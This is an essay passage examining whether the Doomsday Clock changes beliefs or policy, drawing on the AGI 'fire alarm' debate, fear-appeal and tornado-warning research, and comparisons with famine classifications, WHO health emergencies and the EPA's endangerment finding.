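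Yudkowsky argues that people act calm because they don't want to look panicky, and then take one another's calm as a sign that all is well. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows the others hear it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky expects no unmistakable signal that AGI is near, because every sign will be open to argument. When a program won at Go, some people could see a step towards general intelligence, while others could reply that Go was easier than anyone had thought. Experts are no better placed to judge how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within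 two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. He concludes that anyone waiting for an unmistakable signal will wait too long.

Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, replied that even fire alarms don't work that way. She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang, yet the people sitting among actors stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and readily obeyed a person in a safety vest. She suggests that people leave dormitories and schools largely because an authority requires it and staying would mean trouble with the university police.

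If fire alarms work mainly because someone with formal authority stands behind them, the Doomsday Clock will struggle to serve as one for humanity, because it has no such backing. People also know that a fire alarm means they should leave the building, but there is no agreed response to a Clock set at 85 seconds to midnight. Washington and Moscow can both know that the hand has moved without either knowing how the other thinks it should respond.

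Other parts of Grace's account are more favourable to the Clock. An alarm gives people a reason to act that they can cite instead of their own worry. A householder who looks for a fire may seem fussy if he only thought he smelt smoke, but sensible if the alarm rang. An official who is privately worried could likewise cite the Clock and leave a board of experts to answer for the judgement. Grace adds that people build fire alarms deliberately. She thinks a famous scientist's announcement that AI is a problem is more like a fire alarm than an AI's win at Go is, because someone else has taken responsibility for declaring the danger.

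She also doubts that people need one dramatic moment. Concern about genetic engineering in the 1970s began with a few worried scientists and grew, despite opposition, until researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss it. Concern about AI seems to have grown similarly. Roussel and colleagues list a March 2023 open letter that more than 30,000 people signed, a shorter statement two months later whose signers included the heads of leading AI companies, and polls showing wide public support for caution. So far, this evidence supports Grace's view of how concern grows, but it doesn't settle whether gradual concern will produce joint action in time, which was Yudkowsky's worry.

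A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* accepted that alarms are rare in nature but thought this was bad news, because ways of creating common knowledge take effort to build and will be missing wherever nobody has made that effort. On that view, the Clock is valuable simply because the Bulletin has spent almost eighty years making it famous, and a new alarm for AI would start without that fame.

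### If the alarm never stops

Ball argues in the New Statesman that the Bulletin has wasted this fame, because an alert that is always red does not work as an alert. The Clock has never been set more than 17 minutes from midnight, which he compares to a scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99.

A warning that binds nobody gives people little reason to act differently if it sounds almost as often in safe years as in dangerous ones. In an invented example, 20 years in every 100 are dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 95 per cent of the dangerous years and 90 per cent of the safe ones. It therefore sounds in 19 dangerous years and 72 safe ones. Someone who hears it should raise their estimate of the chance that the year is dangerous from 20 per cent to only 21 per cent (19 in 91).

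Publicity cannot make an alarm effective if hearing it does not change anyone's estimate of the danger. Two governments might consider slowing only in a year that is probably dangerous. After hearing the alarm, each will still put the chance that the year is dangerous at 21 per cent, and will know that the other has learnt just as little.

A more selective alarm sounds in 80 per cent of dangerous years and 10 per cent of safe ones, or 16 dangerous years and 8 safe ones in every 100. The chance of danger is 16 in 24, or 67 per cent, when it sounds and 5 per cent when it is silent. People learn far more from it than from the noisier alarm, but it misses four dangerous years in every 100 instead of one. A board that dreads being silent before a catastrophe will be tempted to choose the noisier alarm.

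But Ball assumes that some years are safe, and the danger may be permanent, since thousands of nuclear weapons exist every year. A permanent danger can justify a permanent warning, like the sign on an electricity pylon. If 95 years in every 100 were dangerous in the illustration above, a perfect alarm would sound in those 95, and the nearly useless alarm would sound in about as many. Listeners could not tell the two apart by how often they sounded. They would need separate evidence about the danger, such as how often crises occur or how well the board forecasts them.

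A permanent warning can still alert people who have forgotten the danger or never knew of it, even if it doesn't change from year to year. Penn Today's *The Doomsday Clock reveals how close we are to total annihilation* reports a similar defence by Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. He considers the Clock an imperfect metaphor but an important way to remind people how precarious their existence is.

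The Clock also has more than two positions. Langsdorf drew only the last quarter of the dial, whereas Ball's scale of 1 to 100 would fit a dial that began at noon. Someone who has watched the hand since 1991, as the time left fell from 17 minutes to 85 seconds, a twelfth as long, has learnt that the board thinks things have become much worse. But the hand has not moved back since January 2010, so people under thirty have never seen it do so as adults. Each January they have heard only "worse" or "no better", and the board could make both more informative by showing that it is willing to announce an improvement.

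A constant alarm is a poor signal for joint action, even if it is accurate. *Do Eclipses Cause Rebellions?*, an essay on how people coordinate, argues that an eclipse can serve as a signal to rebels partly because it is rare. If eclipses happened all the time, nobody could organise an uprising around any particular one. A warning that comes every January has the same problem. Even if two governments agree that the danger is permanent, each can assume the other will wait for the next warning.

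## Has anyone acted on the Clock?

People may notice a warning without believing it, or believe it without changing how they live or what they ask of their governments. The Doomsday Clock plainly gets attention, but there is little evidence that it changes beliefs or behaviour, and even less that it changes policy. Most researchers who have used the Clock have treated it as a measure of danger or public fear and have not tested how it affects people.

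### Attention and belief

Even critics of the Clock grant that it is famous. Lawrence Krauss called it a publicity stunt "and a successful one" two years after he stopped chairing the Board of Sponsors (quoted in Walt, 2023, *The ‘Doomsday Clock’ just moved 90 seconds to midnight*).

Many people who borrow the Clock ignore its setting. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, told the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021 that it was "one minute to midnight on that doomsday clock", when the board had set it at 100 seconds. Shapira has a homage to the Clock in his studio that stands at five minutes to midnight, because 85 seconds would look like midnight from a distance. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, did cite the new setting of 90 seconds when he told the General Assembly his priorities for the year in February 2023.

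It is much harder to find out whether the Clock changes what people believe. YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans think the United States is likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 37 per cent think it is not. The poll does not show where they got these views.

Comparing the Clock with older polls does not help much either. At the end of 1983, 52 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least one half. By 1989 only 29 per cent thought so, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992). Over the same period the Clock moved from four minutes to midnight to six. But the Bulletin moved it back because the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1987 abolishing their medium-range nuclear missiles. Americans could watch the signing on television,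 so the treaty could have reduced their fear of war even if they had never heard of the Clock.

The news confounds any comparison between the Clock and public fear of war, because it affects both. The political scientist John Mueller studied decades of American polls in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* and found that threats and troop movements raised people's fear of war, while conciliatory acts lowered it. The Bulletin reacts to many of the same events. Suppose every major crisis raises the share of fearful people from 30 to 50 per cent and also leads the Bulletin to move the hand forward. Fear will then be 20 percentage points higher in the years when the hand moves forward, even if nobody looks at the Clock.

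The public may also influence the Clock. Holz told Shapira that the board considers the present so risky partly because people do not seem to think it is. He said that people took the danger seriously during the Cold War, which helped, and that the same danger is worse when everyone is relaxed about it. So if the public stops worrying, the board has a reason to move the hand forward. A researcher who saw fear fall as the hand advanced might wrongly conclude that the Clock reassures people, when the fall in fear may have led the board to move the hand.

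### Saving, share prices and health

In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod used the Clock to study how much Americans save. He reasoned that people who expect a nuclear war have less reason to save, since they may not live to spend the money. He tried two kinds of measures of the public's fear, one based on the Clock's setting and the other on the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. With both kinds, private saving was a good deal lower when the measured threat was greater, though he did not regard the tests as conclusive.

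Slemrod used the Clock to measure public fear. His method works if the setting roughly tracks that fear, which could happen simply because both follow the news. He also had little data, because the Bulletin had moved the hand only eleven times by 1986. Anything else that affected saving and changed at about the same times could have misled him.

The later study with Bruce Russett avoided this difficulty by comparing individuals. Interviewers telephoned Americans in April and October 1990 and asked about their savings and their fear of nuclear war. Russett and Slemrod found that people who thought a war more likely were less likely to be saving at all and planned to save less, even after allowing for many differences in income, background and psychology. The result strengthens the case that fear of war discourages saving, but it cannot show that the Clock does. The Clock's setting was the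 same for everyone interviewed in the same month, so it can't explain why some were more frightened than others.

Investors seem to ignore the Clock. In *Doom and the Stock Market*, LeCompte compared the Clock's setting in each year from 1947 to 2025 with that year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The correlation was −0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The setting accounted for half of one per cent of the variation in returns, and shares did very slightly better when the hand was closer to midnight. Shifting the comparison by up to four years in either direction made no real difference. The investment firm Hull Tactical compared changes in the setting with later movements in the index and found a correlation of 0.06. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 0.29, so the data are too sparse to rule out a modest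 effect.

Markets do react to nuclear danger when the news is fresh. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street*, studied share prices after President Kennedy revealed the presence of Soviet missiles in Cuba on the evening of 22 October 1962. American shares fell 2.63 per cent the next trading day. Companies headquartered in the ten most populous urban areas, which both the public and government planners thought likelier targets, did 0.73 percentage points worse than the rest. The gap narrowed as the crisis eased. Kennedy's announcement was news to investors, whereas the Clock's statement mostly assesses events they read about months before.

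A flat market is also weak evidence that investors don't believe the board. In a 1963 survey that Finer cites, most Americans thought the country could recover from a nuclear war, so it made sense to own the companies most likely to survive one. But an investor who fully expects the end of civilisation has no obvious share to buy or sell. Annual returns would also hide a small dip on the day of the announcement.

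The claims about health are more striking, but it is much easier to find other explanations for them. Samuel Justin Sinclair and David Silbersweig, researchers at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, published a study in the Bulletin's own journal, which the hospital group publicised. They found that when the Clock stood closer to midnight, American death rates were higher for suicide, accidents, Alzheimer's disease, and alcohol and drug disorders, and lower for cancer, HIV and diabetes.

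Since 1991, the Clock's hand has moved mostly toward midnight. Any cause of death that grew more common over those decades will therefore appear linked to a Clock nearer midnight, and any that became rarer will appear linked to one farther from it. Deaths from HIV fell because of new drugs in the 1990s, and deaths from Alzheimer's rose as the population aged. If this evidence showed that the Clock makes people drink more, it would also show that the Clock protects them from HIV. The researchers call the work a first step and suggest only that the setting may capture something about the state of society that also affects health.

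### How to test the Clock itself

An experiment could separate the Clock's effect from that of the news. A polling firm could give a large sample the same summary of the year's events and tell a randomly chosen half that the Clock stands at 85 seconds to midnight. Any later difference between the two halves in fear, or in willingness to write to a legislator, could then be attributed to the Clock.

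The January announcement also provides a natural test, because the world's dangers are usually much the same the day after it as the day before, but the Clock has been widely reported in between. Pollsters could ask one random sample the day before and another the day after. If 46 per cent of people expect a nuclear war beforehand, as in the YouGov poll, each sample would need about 4,300 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of three points. A second pair of polls a month later would show whether the effect had lasted.

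A test like this would still measure only opinion. Someone who tells a pollster that nuclear war is likely may do nothing about it.

### Have governments listened?

The best evidence of influence on policy would be a law, treaty or order that its makers credited at least partly to the Clock, for example in a cabinet paper or memoir. The Bulletin would have good reason to publicise such a case, but it mentions none in its 2026 statement and complains that the major powers did the opposite of what the board had urged. In January 2025 the board had asked the United States, China and Russia to begin good-faith discussions of the dangers it described. A year later, the Bulletin reported that countries with nuclear weapons had "failed to talk about strategic stability or arms control", let alone disarmament.

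New START expired on 5 February 2026, nine days after the board announced the Clock's new setting, and nothing replaced it. Holz told Shapira the following week that "most people didn't even notice", which he found "super depressing". He considers the expiry among the most consequential recent events. He said that if a new arms race ends in a third world war, any survivors will be able to point to the expiry as the turning point.

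Holz was giving his impression, and no poll supports it. It is still uncomfortable for the Bulletin. The new setting of 85 seconds had just made headlines around the world, but if he is right, few of the people who saw them followed the treaty that the statement warned about or knew what was about to happen.

The expiry is only weak evidence about whether the Clock has influence, as a renewal would have been. Suppose a proposal has a 40 per cent chance of adoption without the Clock's help and a 50 per cent chance with it. Adoption then multiplies the odds that the Clock helps by 50/40, or 1.25, and rejection multiplies them by 50/60, or about 0.83. It would take a long series of such outcomes to show an effect of this size.

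Even when governments do what the board asks, it is hard to credit the Clock, because others had already proposed most of it. In its 2026 paper on nuclear risk, the board asked the United States and Russia to keep to New START's limits after the treaty lapsed, but Vladimir Putin had publicly offered in September 2025 to do so for a year if the United States did the same. The board also wants governments to prevent the creation of mirror life, which scientists from nine countries had called for in December 2024. It wants the great powers to discuss AI in nuclear command as well. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so a later understanding between their countries might build on that one rather than respond to the board.

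The board asked nuclear-armed states, among other requests, to continue observing the moratorium on explosive tests. The United States has done so for more than three decades, Truthout notes. If it conducts no test, it will have done what the board asked, though perhaps without anyone in the White House having read the statement.

Others warn about the same dangers, often with more standing. Walt points out that the United Nations and other organisations, many better funded than the Bulletin, also study these threats. Guterres said in 2022 that humanity was "one miscalculation away from nuclear annihilation". A president who became worried that year might have been listening to him, to the Bulletin or to a general.

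The Clock's influence would be easiest to trace if the board proposed something specific that nobody else was proposing. If a government adopted the proposal soon afterwards in similar words, that would be hard to explain without the board's influence. But the board has a reason to back proposals that many others support, because these are more likely to succeed, and a board that wants to reduce the danger should care more about that than about who gets the credit.

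### Evidence from other warnings

Researchers have studied other kinds of warning much more thoroughly, and some of their findings bear on the Clock. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, covering more than 27,000 people, on fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by describing the harm that may come to them. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 of a standard deviation, so a typical person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of those who did not. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do about the danger. The researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired.

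This supports the view that a frightening symbol can work, but most of these messages concerned matters such as smoking or medical screening, where the frightened person is also the one who can act. A citizen who learns that it is 85 seconds to midnight cannot resume talks with Russia, and the board asks citizens only to insist that their leaders act. It could give them more to act on by naming a bill, the legislators who will vote on it and the date of the vote.

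Research on tornado warnings suggests that people learn to ignore repeated false alarms. Roughly three in four American tornado warnings have been false. In a 2009 study of tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in places where recent warnings had more often been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

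JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2019 from four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. Residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say that they took shelter. The two studies measured different things, and people's survey answers may not match what they do during a warning. The data on deaths seem to be stronger evidence, though counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

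The survey finding about perceptions may matter more for the Clock than either result. People can learn the same day that a tornado warning was false, but nobody can say whether the Clock's 1984 setting was a false alarm, because the absence of nuclear war that year may have been luck. Whether the public tires of the Clock will therefore depend on whether people think it exaggerates, which they may judge by their politics or by how often they have heard its warnings.

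The US government once ran an alarm with a similar design. From March 2002 the Homeland Security Advisory System showed the risk of a terrorist attack on a scale of five colours, from green through blue, yellow and orange to red. The level never fell below yellow, and for air travel it stayed at orange for more than four years from August 2006. Federal agencies had to take set precautions at each level, but the government mostly told the public to be vigilant. A review panel reported in 2009 that many people had become indifferent to the system or lost confidence in it.

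In April 2011 the US government replaced its colour-coded terrorism warnings with alerts that describe a particular threat where possible, tell people what to do and expire on a stated date unless officials renew them. Normally no alert is in force, so a new one stands out. A Clock setting, by contrast, stands until the board changes it, so there is always one on display. The board could keep the Clock and still borrow from the alert system, for instance by issuing a short warning about New START with the expiry date in the headline.

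### Paralysis

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies threats to humanity's survival, has objected that the Clock presents a "grab bag of threats", which may make people feel that nothing can be done. Rühle, who works at NATO, quotes him as saying, "You can't live your life at 3 minutes to midnight". Rühle argues that talk of doomsday may spur some people into activism but turn others into fatalists. He adds that it makes gradual reforms look worthless, because a modest treaty seems too small a response to the end of the world.

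He also describes how Katherine Pandora, an American professor, had her students design their own doomsday clocks. Many resented the physicists for starting the dial in the last 15 minutes before midnight and set their own hands at nine, ten or eleven o'clock. They still thought nuclear weapons were important, but had more faith that people could manage the danger.

Research on fear appeals partly answers Sandberg. If frightening messages commonly paralysed people, Tannenbaum and colleagues should have found more cases in which they backfired. But those messages usually described one danger with one remedy, whereas the Clock combines several dangers, each with its own remedies, so his worry about the grab bag remains. Rühle's point about gradual reform is weaker, since the board mostly requested gradual measures in 2026. However, the picture of the Clock shows none of this, and far more people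 see the picture than read the requests.

People close to the Clock recognise the problem of despair. John Mecklin discussed it with Salon (2026) as he prepared to retire after 15 years at the Bulletin.

### Could the Clock make things worse?

Vaughan (2018), in *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of*, makes the more serious charge that the Clock, though well-meant, could increase the danger it describes. DT Next's *Mobilising fear*, an essay first published by The Conversation, explains how constant alarm might have this effect. It argues that the US government encouraged a sense of urgency about the Soviet threat during the Cold War. Worried citizens built bunkers, billions of dollars went to the arms industry, and officials used the emergency to justify secrecy. A leader today could likewise cite the Clock as a reason to build more weapons or silence critics.

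Experiments suggest that the effect of fear depends on what people are afraid of. The War Prevention Initiative summarises two surveys from 2018 that asked Americans whether they would support a nuclear strike. They were less likely to do so when given vivid information about what the weapons would do to a city, or when told of an explicit risk of retaliation. Fear of the consequences therefore seems to reduce support for a strike, but fear of an enemy could easily increase it. The Clock's face doesn't show which of these fears viewers should feel.

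Their decision could matter, because officials respond to the public's views. *Atomic Responsiveness* reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American officials, who read about imaginary crises with varying levels of public support for a nuclear strike. High support made them noticeably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none, but made less difference to whether they endorsed retaliation. Vaughan's fear and the Bulletin's hope both rest on the assumption that a frightened public can move its leaders, though none of this shows that the Clock has ever pushed a government towards war.

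### Does the board take sides?

Conservative critics say the Clock has become partisan. In *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (American Spectator, 2026), the sociologist Anne Hendershott accuses the Bulletin of treating the United States as the main source of global instability and of sharing elite institutions' hostility to President Trump. She argues that the American strikes on Iran set its nuclear programme back by up to two years, and that the hand should therefore have moved away from midnight. She also notes that Jerry Brown, the Bulletin's executive chair, is a former Democratic governor and not a scientist.

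Her best evidence is a comparison from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In 2016, under President Obama, North Korea tested two nuclear devices and the board did not move the hand. In January 2020, under Trump, the board moved it forward and complained about the lack of progress with North Korea, which had not tested a nuclear device for more than two years. The timing weakens the comparison, because the second 2016 test took place in September, eight months after that year's announcement, and the board did move the hand at the next one. But Trump was president by then, and Drollette (2017), in *Thanks to Trump, the Doomsday Clock Advances Toward Midnight*, relays the board's own remark that this was the first time it had moved the hand largely because of one person's statements, which it defended on the grounds that a president's words matter.

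The Clock's long record does not favour Democrats. Six of the eight backward moves came under Republican presidents, including the largest, under George H. W. Bush in 1991. But earlier boards made those decisions, and the recent record looks different at first. Five of the six announcements made while Trump was in office moved the hand forward, compared with one of the four made under Biden.

But each setting mainly reflects the year before. When a new president takes office, the January announcement comes a few days after the inauguration and mostly concerns the previous president's last year. Matching each setting to the year it covers gives a fairer count.

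| Year under review | President for that year | What the board did the following January |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Obama | Forward 30 seconds |
| 2017 | Trump | Forward 30 seconds |
| 2018 | Trump | No change |
| 2019 | Trump | Forward 20 seconds |
| 2020 | Trump | No change |
| 2021 | Biden | No change |
| 2022 | Biden | Forward 10 seconds |
| 2023 | Biden | No change |
| 2024 | Biden | Forward 1 second |
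| 2025 | Trump | Forward 4 seconds |

The board moved the hand forward after three of Trump's five years and two of Biden's four. Those rates are similar, but the moves after Trump's years were larger. That could reflect bias or greater danger, and ten announcements are too few to tell which.

Critics can find more support in the wording of the 2026 statement than in the Clock's settings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that the Trump administration had "essentially declared war on renewable energy", and it criticised the president's revocation of the executive order on AI. But it also credited him with "a glimmer of hope" early in 2025, when he tried to stop the war in Ukraine and suggested that the major powers pursue denuclearisation, and it blamed Russia and China by name. If a board thinks a government's policies are dangerous, it can't reasonably omit them because of the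 party in power.

Even a fair criticism can alienate part of the Clock's audience, which is already divided. In the YouGov poll, 57 per cent of Democrats but only 37 per cent of Republicans thought a nuclear war involving the United States was likely within ten years. The board asked Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy" when Republicans controlled both houses, so the request needed Republican votes, but its wording gave Republicans a reason to stop reading.

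## What happens when a declaration does trigger obligations?

Congress could ignore the board's appeal over renewable energy without giving a reason. By contrast, from 2009 until 2026 the Clean Air Act required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission standards for greenhouse gases from new vehicles, because the agency had formally found that these gases endanger people.

Other official alarms fall between the Clock and that finding. A famine classification has a strict numerical test but creates no legal duties. An international health emergency is declared under binding rules, but the declaration adds few duties to those that states already have. Anyone who wishes the Clock had legal force can learn from all three, because each has met resistance from people who expected to lose from it.

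### Famine by numbers

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-phase scale of hunger, run by a partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and regional bodies. Phase 5 is famine. As the IPC (2025) defines it, an area is in famine when it reaches three thresholds:

- at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished, which usually means dangerously thin for their height;
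- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a city of 500,000, two deaths per 10,000 people a day means 100 deaths a day. The thresholds apply to areas, so a family can be starving in a district that is not in famine, either because fewer than a fifth of households are as badly off or because deaths have not yet risen far enough.

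Analysts inside the country, usually working with its government, make the first assessment. If their figures point to famine, or if they cannot agree, the IPC calls in its Famine Review Committee, a small group of outside experts on food, nutrition and mortality. When the data are too limited for a full classification, the committee can use a weaker label, "Famine Likely", as FEWS NET (2024), a US-funded early warning network, explains. The IPC only classifies, and governments and UN officials declare a famine, though the distinction is rarely made in headlines.

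On 22 August 2025 the committee announced that Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, was in famine as of 15 August. The Food Security Cluster (2025), which coordinates food aid, reported that more than half a million people across the Gaza Strip faced starvation, destitution and death, and that another 1.07 million were one phase below. The committee expected the famine to spread to two more governorates by the end of September. The World Food Programme noted that the IPC had issued four earlier warnings about Gaza since November 2023.

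The famine announcement cited "reasonable evidence", which is a grade of proof. International IDEA's *Global hunger monitor declares state of famine in Gaza Governorate* (2025) reports that analysts need clear evidence on at least two of the three thresholds and may then infer the third from other information. In Gaza, the evidence on deaths was the weakest because a collapsing health system could no longer count everyone who died of hunger or disease.

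Israel's government rejected the finding and demanded that the IPC retract it. Its officials objected that the analysts had accepted a child malnutrition rate of 15 per cent, half the published threshold. The IPC replied that 30 per cent applies when health workers compare children's weight with their height, and that it had long used 15 per cent when they could only measure the upper arm. The IPC has the stronger case, because its older manuals already allowed the arm measurement. An outsider could look up the rules in this dispute, which is not possible for the Doomsday Clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight.

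A numerical test only works if someone can collect the numbers. The committee thought conditions in North Gaza might be as bad as in Gaza City or worse, but restricted access had left it with too little data to classify the area. Whoever controls the roads into a hungry district can therefore keep it from being recorded as meeting the threshold by blocking data collection.

The famine finding created no new legal duty for Israel or anyone else. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded by pointing to existing duties. Al Jazeera's *What has led to a famine being confirmed in Gaza?* quotes him as saying that Israel, as the occupying power, had "unequivocal obligations" to ensure that food and medicine got in. Those obligations did not depend on whether the famine thresholds were met. The committee could only urge action. It called the famine "entirely man-made", and the IPC (2025) published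 its plea for an immediate response, with a warning that even a few days' delay would cost lives.

Israel did not change its plans after the famine finding. The day before the announcement, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had approved an offensive to occupy Gaza City that was expected to displace more than 800,000 people, according to Axios' *Famine in Gaza confirmed by hunger monitor for first time* (2025). The offensive went ahead in September. In October, seven weeks after the finding, negotiations led by the United States produced a ceasefire, which let in more food. It would be hard to show that the finding brought about the ceasefire. In December, the IPC assessed new data and reported that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

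Famine declarations have had more effect on donors. In Somalia in 2011, aid agencies struggled to raise money during months of forecasts and received far more once the UN declared a famine that July. By then, about half of the roughly 260,000 people who died in the famine were already dead. Because the test for famine counts deaths, a declaration is hard to dismiss as alarmism but comes late by design.

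### An emergency that mostly produces advice

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the present International Health Regulations in 2005, and they bind nearly every country. Their most important duties apply whether or not anyone has declared an emergency. Each state must maintain the ability to detect outbreaks and must notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event might become an international emergency.

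Officials decide whether a state must report an event by answering four questions. Is the event's impact on health serious? Is it unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the state must report the event. It must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza without going through the questions.

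A "public health emergency of international concern" is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. WHO's Director-General alone decides whether to declare one, after convening an Emergency Committee of outside experts for advice and consulting the affected country. In July 2022, the mpox committee leaned nine to six against declaring an emergency, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one.

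Once the WHO Director-General declares an emergency, governments must do very little that they did not have to do before. He issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or stepping up surveillance, which the International Health Regulations define as non-binding advice. They lapse after three months unless he renews them. A state that goes beyond the advice and turns travellers away must send WHO its health reasons, but WHO cannot fine it or lift the ban. The emergency lasts until the Director-General ends it after consulting the committee. The one for COVID-19 lasted more than three years, and the one for polio, declared in May 2014, was still in force more than eleven years later.

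The best-documented failures have been delays. The West African Ebola epidemic came to light in Guinea in March 2014, and in June the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières said it was out of control. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, concluded in 2015 that the delay was significant and unjustifiable. Internal messages obtained by the Associated Press showed that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June but worried that it would anger the affected countries, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca.

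Those worries were reasonable. The Stocking panel also found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not called for. As a result, three of the poorest countries in the world lost flights, trade and visiting health workers. Governments had no legal duty to impose these measures, and the official advice was to keep borders open. WHO's officials hesitated because of what other governments would do on their own.

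COVID-19 followed a similar course, but faster. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree, so Tedros waited until 30 January to declare an emergency. Over that week, confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818, partly because laboratories were catching up with people who were already ill. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that he could have declared the emergency a week earlier.

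The panel was harsher about what happened next. It called February 2020 a lost month, in which many governments watched the virus spread and made few preparations despite having received the highest alert available under international health law. Many acted only after 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word that then had no legal meaning in the Regulations. By that point there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries and northern Italy's hospitals were overflowing, so the word only partly explains why governments acted. Still, it seems to have reached people whom the official phrase had not, which casts some doubt on the idea that governments respond to a warning because of its legal standing.

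Governments were quicker to close borders. The committee had advised against travel and trade restrictions in January, yet by 27 February, 38 countries had told WHO of measures that significantly interfered with traffic. Some of those governments may have been right, because cutting travel early can delay an epidemic's arrival and give hospitals time to prepare. But the advice was meant partly to keep countries willing to report outbreaks, which was also a real concern. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for detecting variants well. A health ministry that finds the next variant will remember this, and its duty to notify within 24 hours begins only when it has finished assessing what it found.

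WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024, partly in answer to February 2020. The amendments came into force in September 2025 for the countries that had not rejected them (the United States had). They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that also meets the following conditions, or in the case of the first three is at high risk of doing so:

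1. It is spreading widely to and within several states.
2. It is overwhelming their health systems.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
4. It requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated action across the whole of government and society.

The new label gives a legal definition to "pandemic", the word people listened to in March 2020, but WHO's recommendations are still not binding. The firmest new duty falls on WHO, which must work to remove barriers to vaccines and medicines during any international emergency. States also promise to help one another, "subject to applicable law and available resources", which leaves them considerable discretion over how much they do.

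Declaring a pandemic emergency may have greater consequences in the future. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to a fifth of their vaccines, tests and treatments during such an emergency, at least half of that as a donation. The negotiators left the details to an annex. If the arrangement takes effect, companies and the governments that host them will have a direct financial interest in whether the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency.

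### A finding the agency had to act on

In the United States, the link between alarm and legal duty was much closer for a time. Under Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, the EPA Administrator "shall by regulation prescribe" standards for any pollutant from new motor vehicles that, in the Administrator's judgment, causes or contributes to dangerous air pollution. The test for that danger, as quoted in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), is whether the pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Administrator has to exercise judgment about the danger, but "shall" means that a finding of danger must be followed by standards.

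Congress wanted the EPA to act before people fell ill. The 1965 law referred to pollution "which endangers" health or welfare, and in 1977 Congress changed the wording to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" them. An endangerment finding can therefore rest on a forecast, whereas a famine classification requires that people have already died.

The Clean Air Act did not say when the EPA Administrator had to judge whether a pollutant endangered public health or welfare, and opponents of regulation used that gap for a decade. In October 1999, nineteen environmental organisations asked the EPA to regulate carbon dioxide and three other greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The agency took comments from nearly 50,000 people and refused in September 2003. It argued that these gases were not "air pollutants" under the Act and that, even if they were, regulating them would conflict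 with President Bush's policy of voluntary measures and international talks.

Massachusetts and others sued the EPA. In April 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the agency, five votes to four, in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court’s First Climate Change Decision* notes that much of the majority opinion dealt with whether Massachusetts was entitled to sue. The majority also held that the Act's definition of an air pollutant covers "all airborne compounds of whatever stripe". The Court told the EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases met the statutory test, or to explain why the science was too uncertain to decide, and to stop relying on policy reasons unrelated to that test. It did not order the agency to find that the gases are dangerous.

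The EPA's staff then did what the Court had asked, and in December 2007 the agency emailed the White House a document concluding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. White House officials knew what the attachment was and declined to open it. Their refusal shows how much can depend on one formal act, since they would have had no such reason to avoid an email that only repeated what climate scientists had been saying for years. In 2008 the EPA instead published a discussion paper, in which the Administrator warned that regulation could affect "every household in the land".

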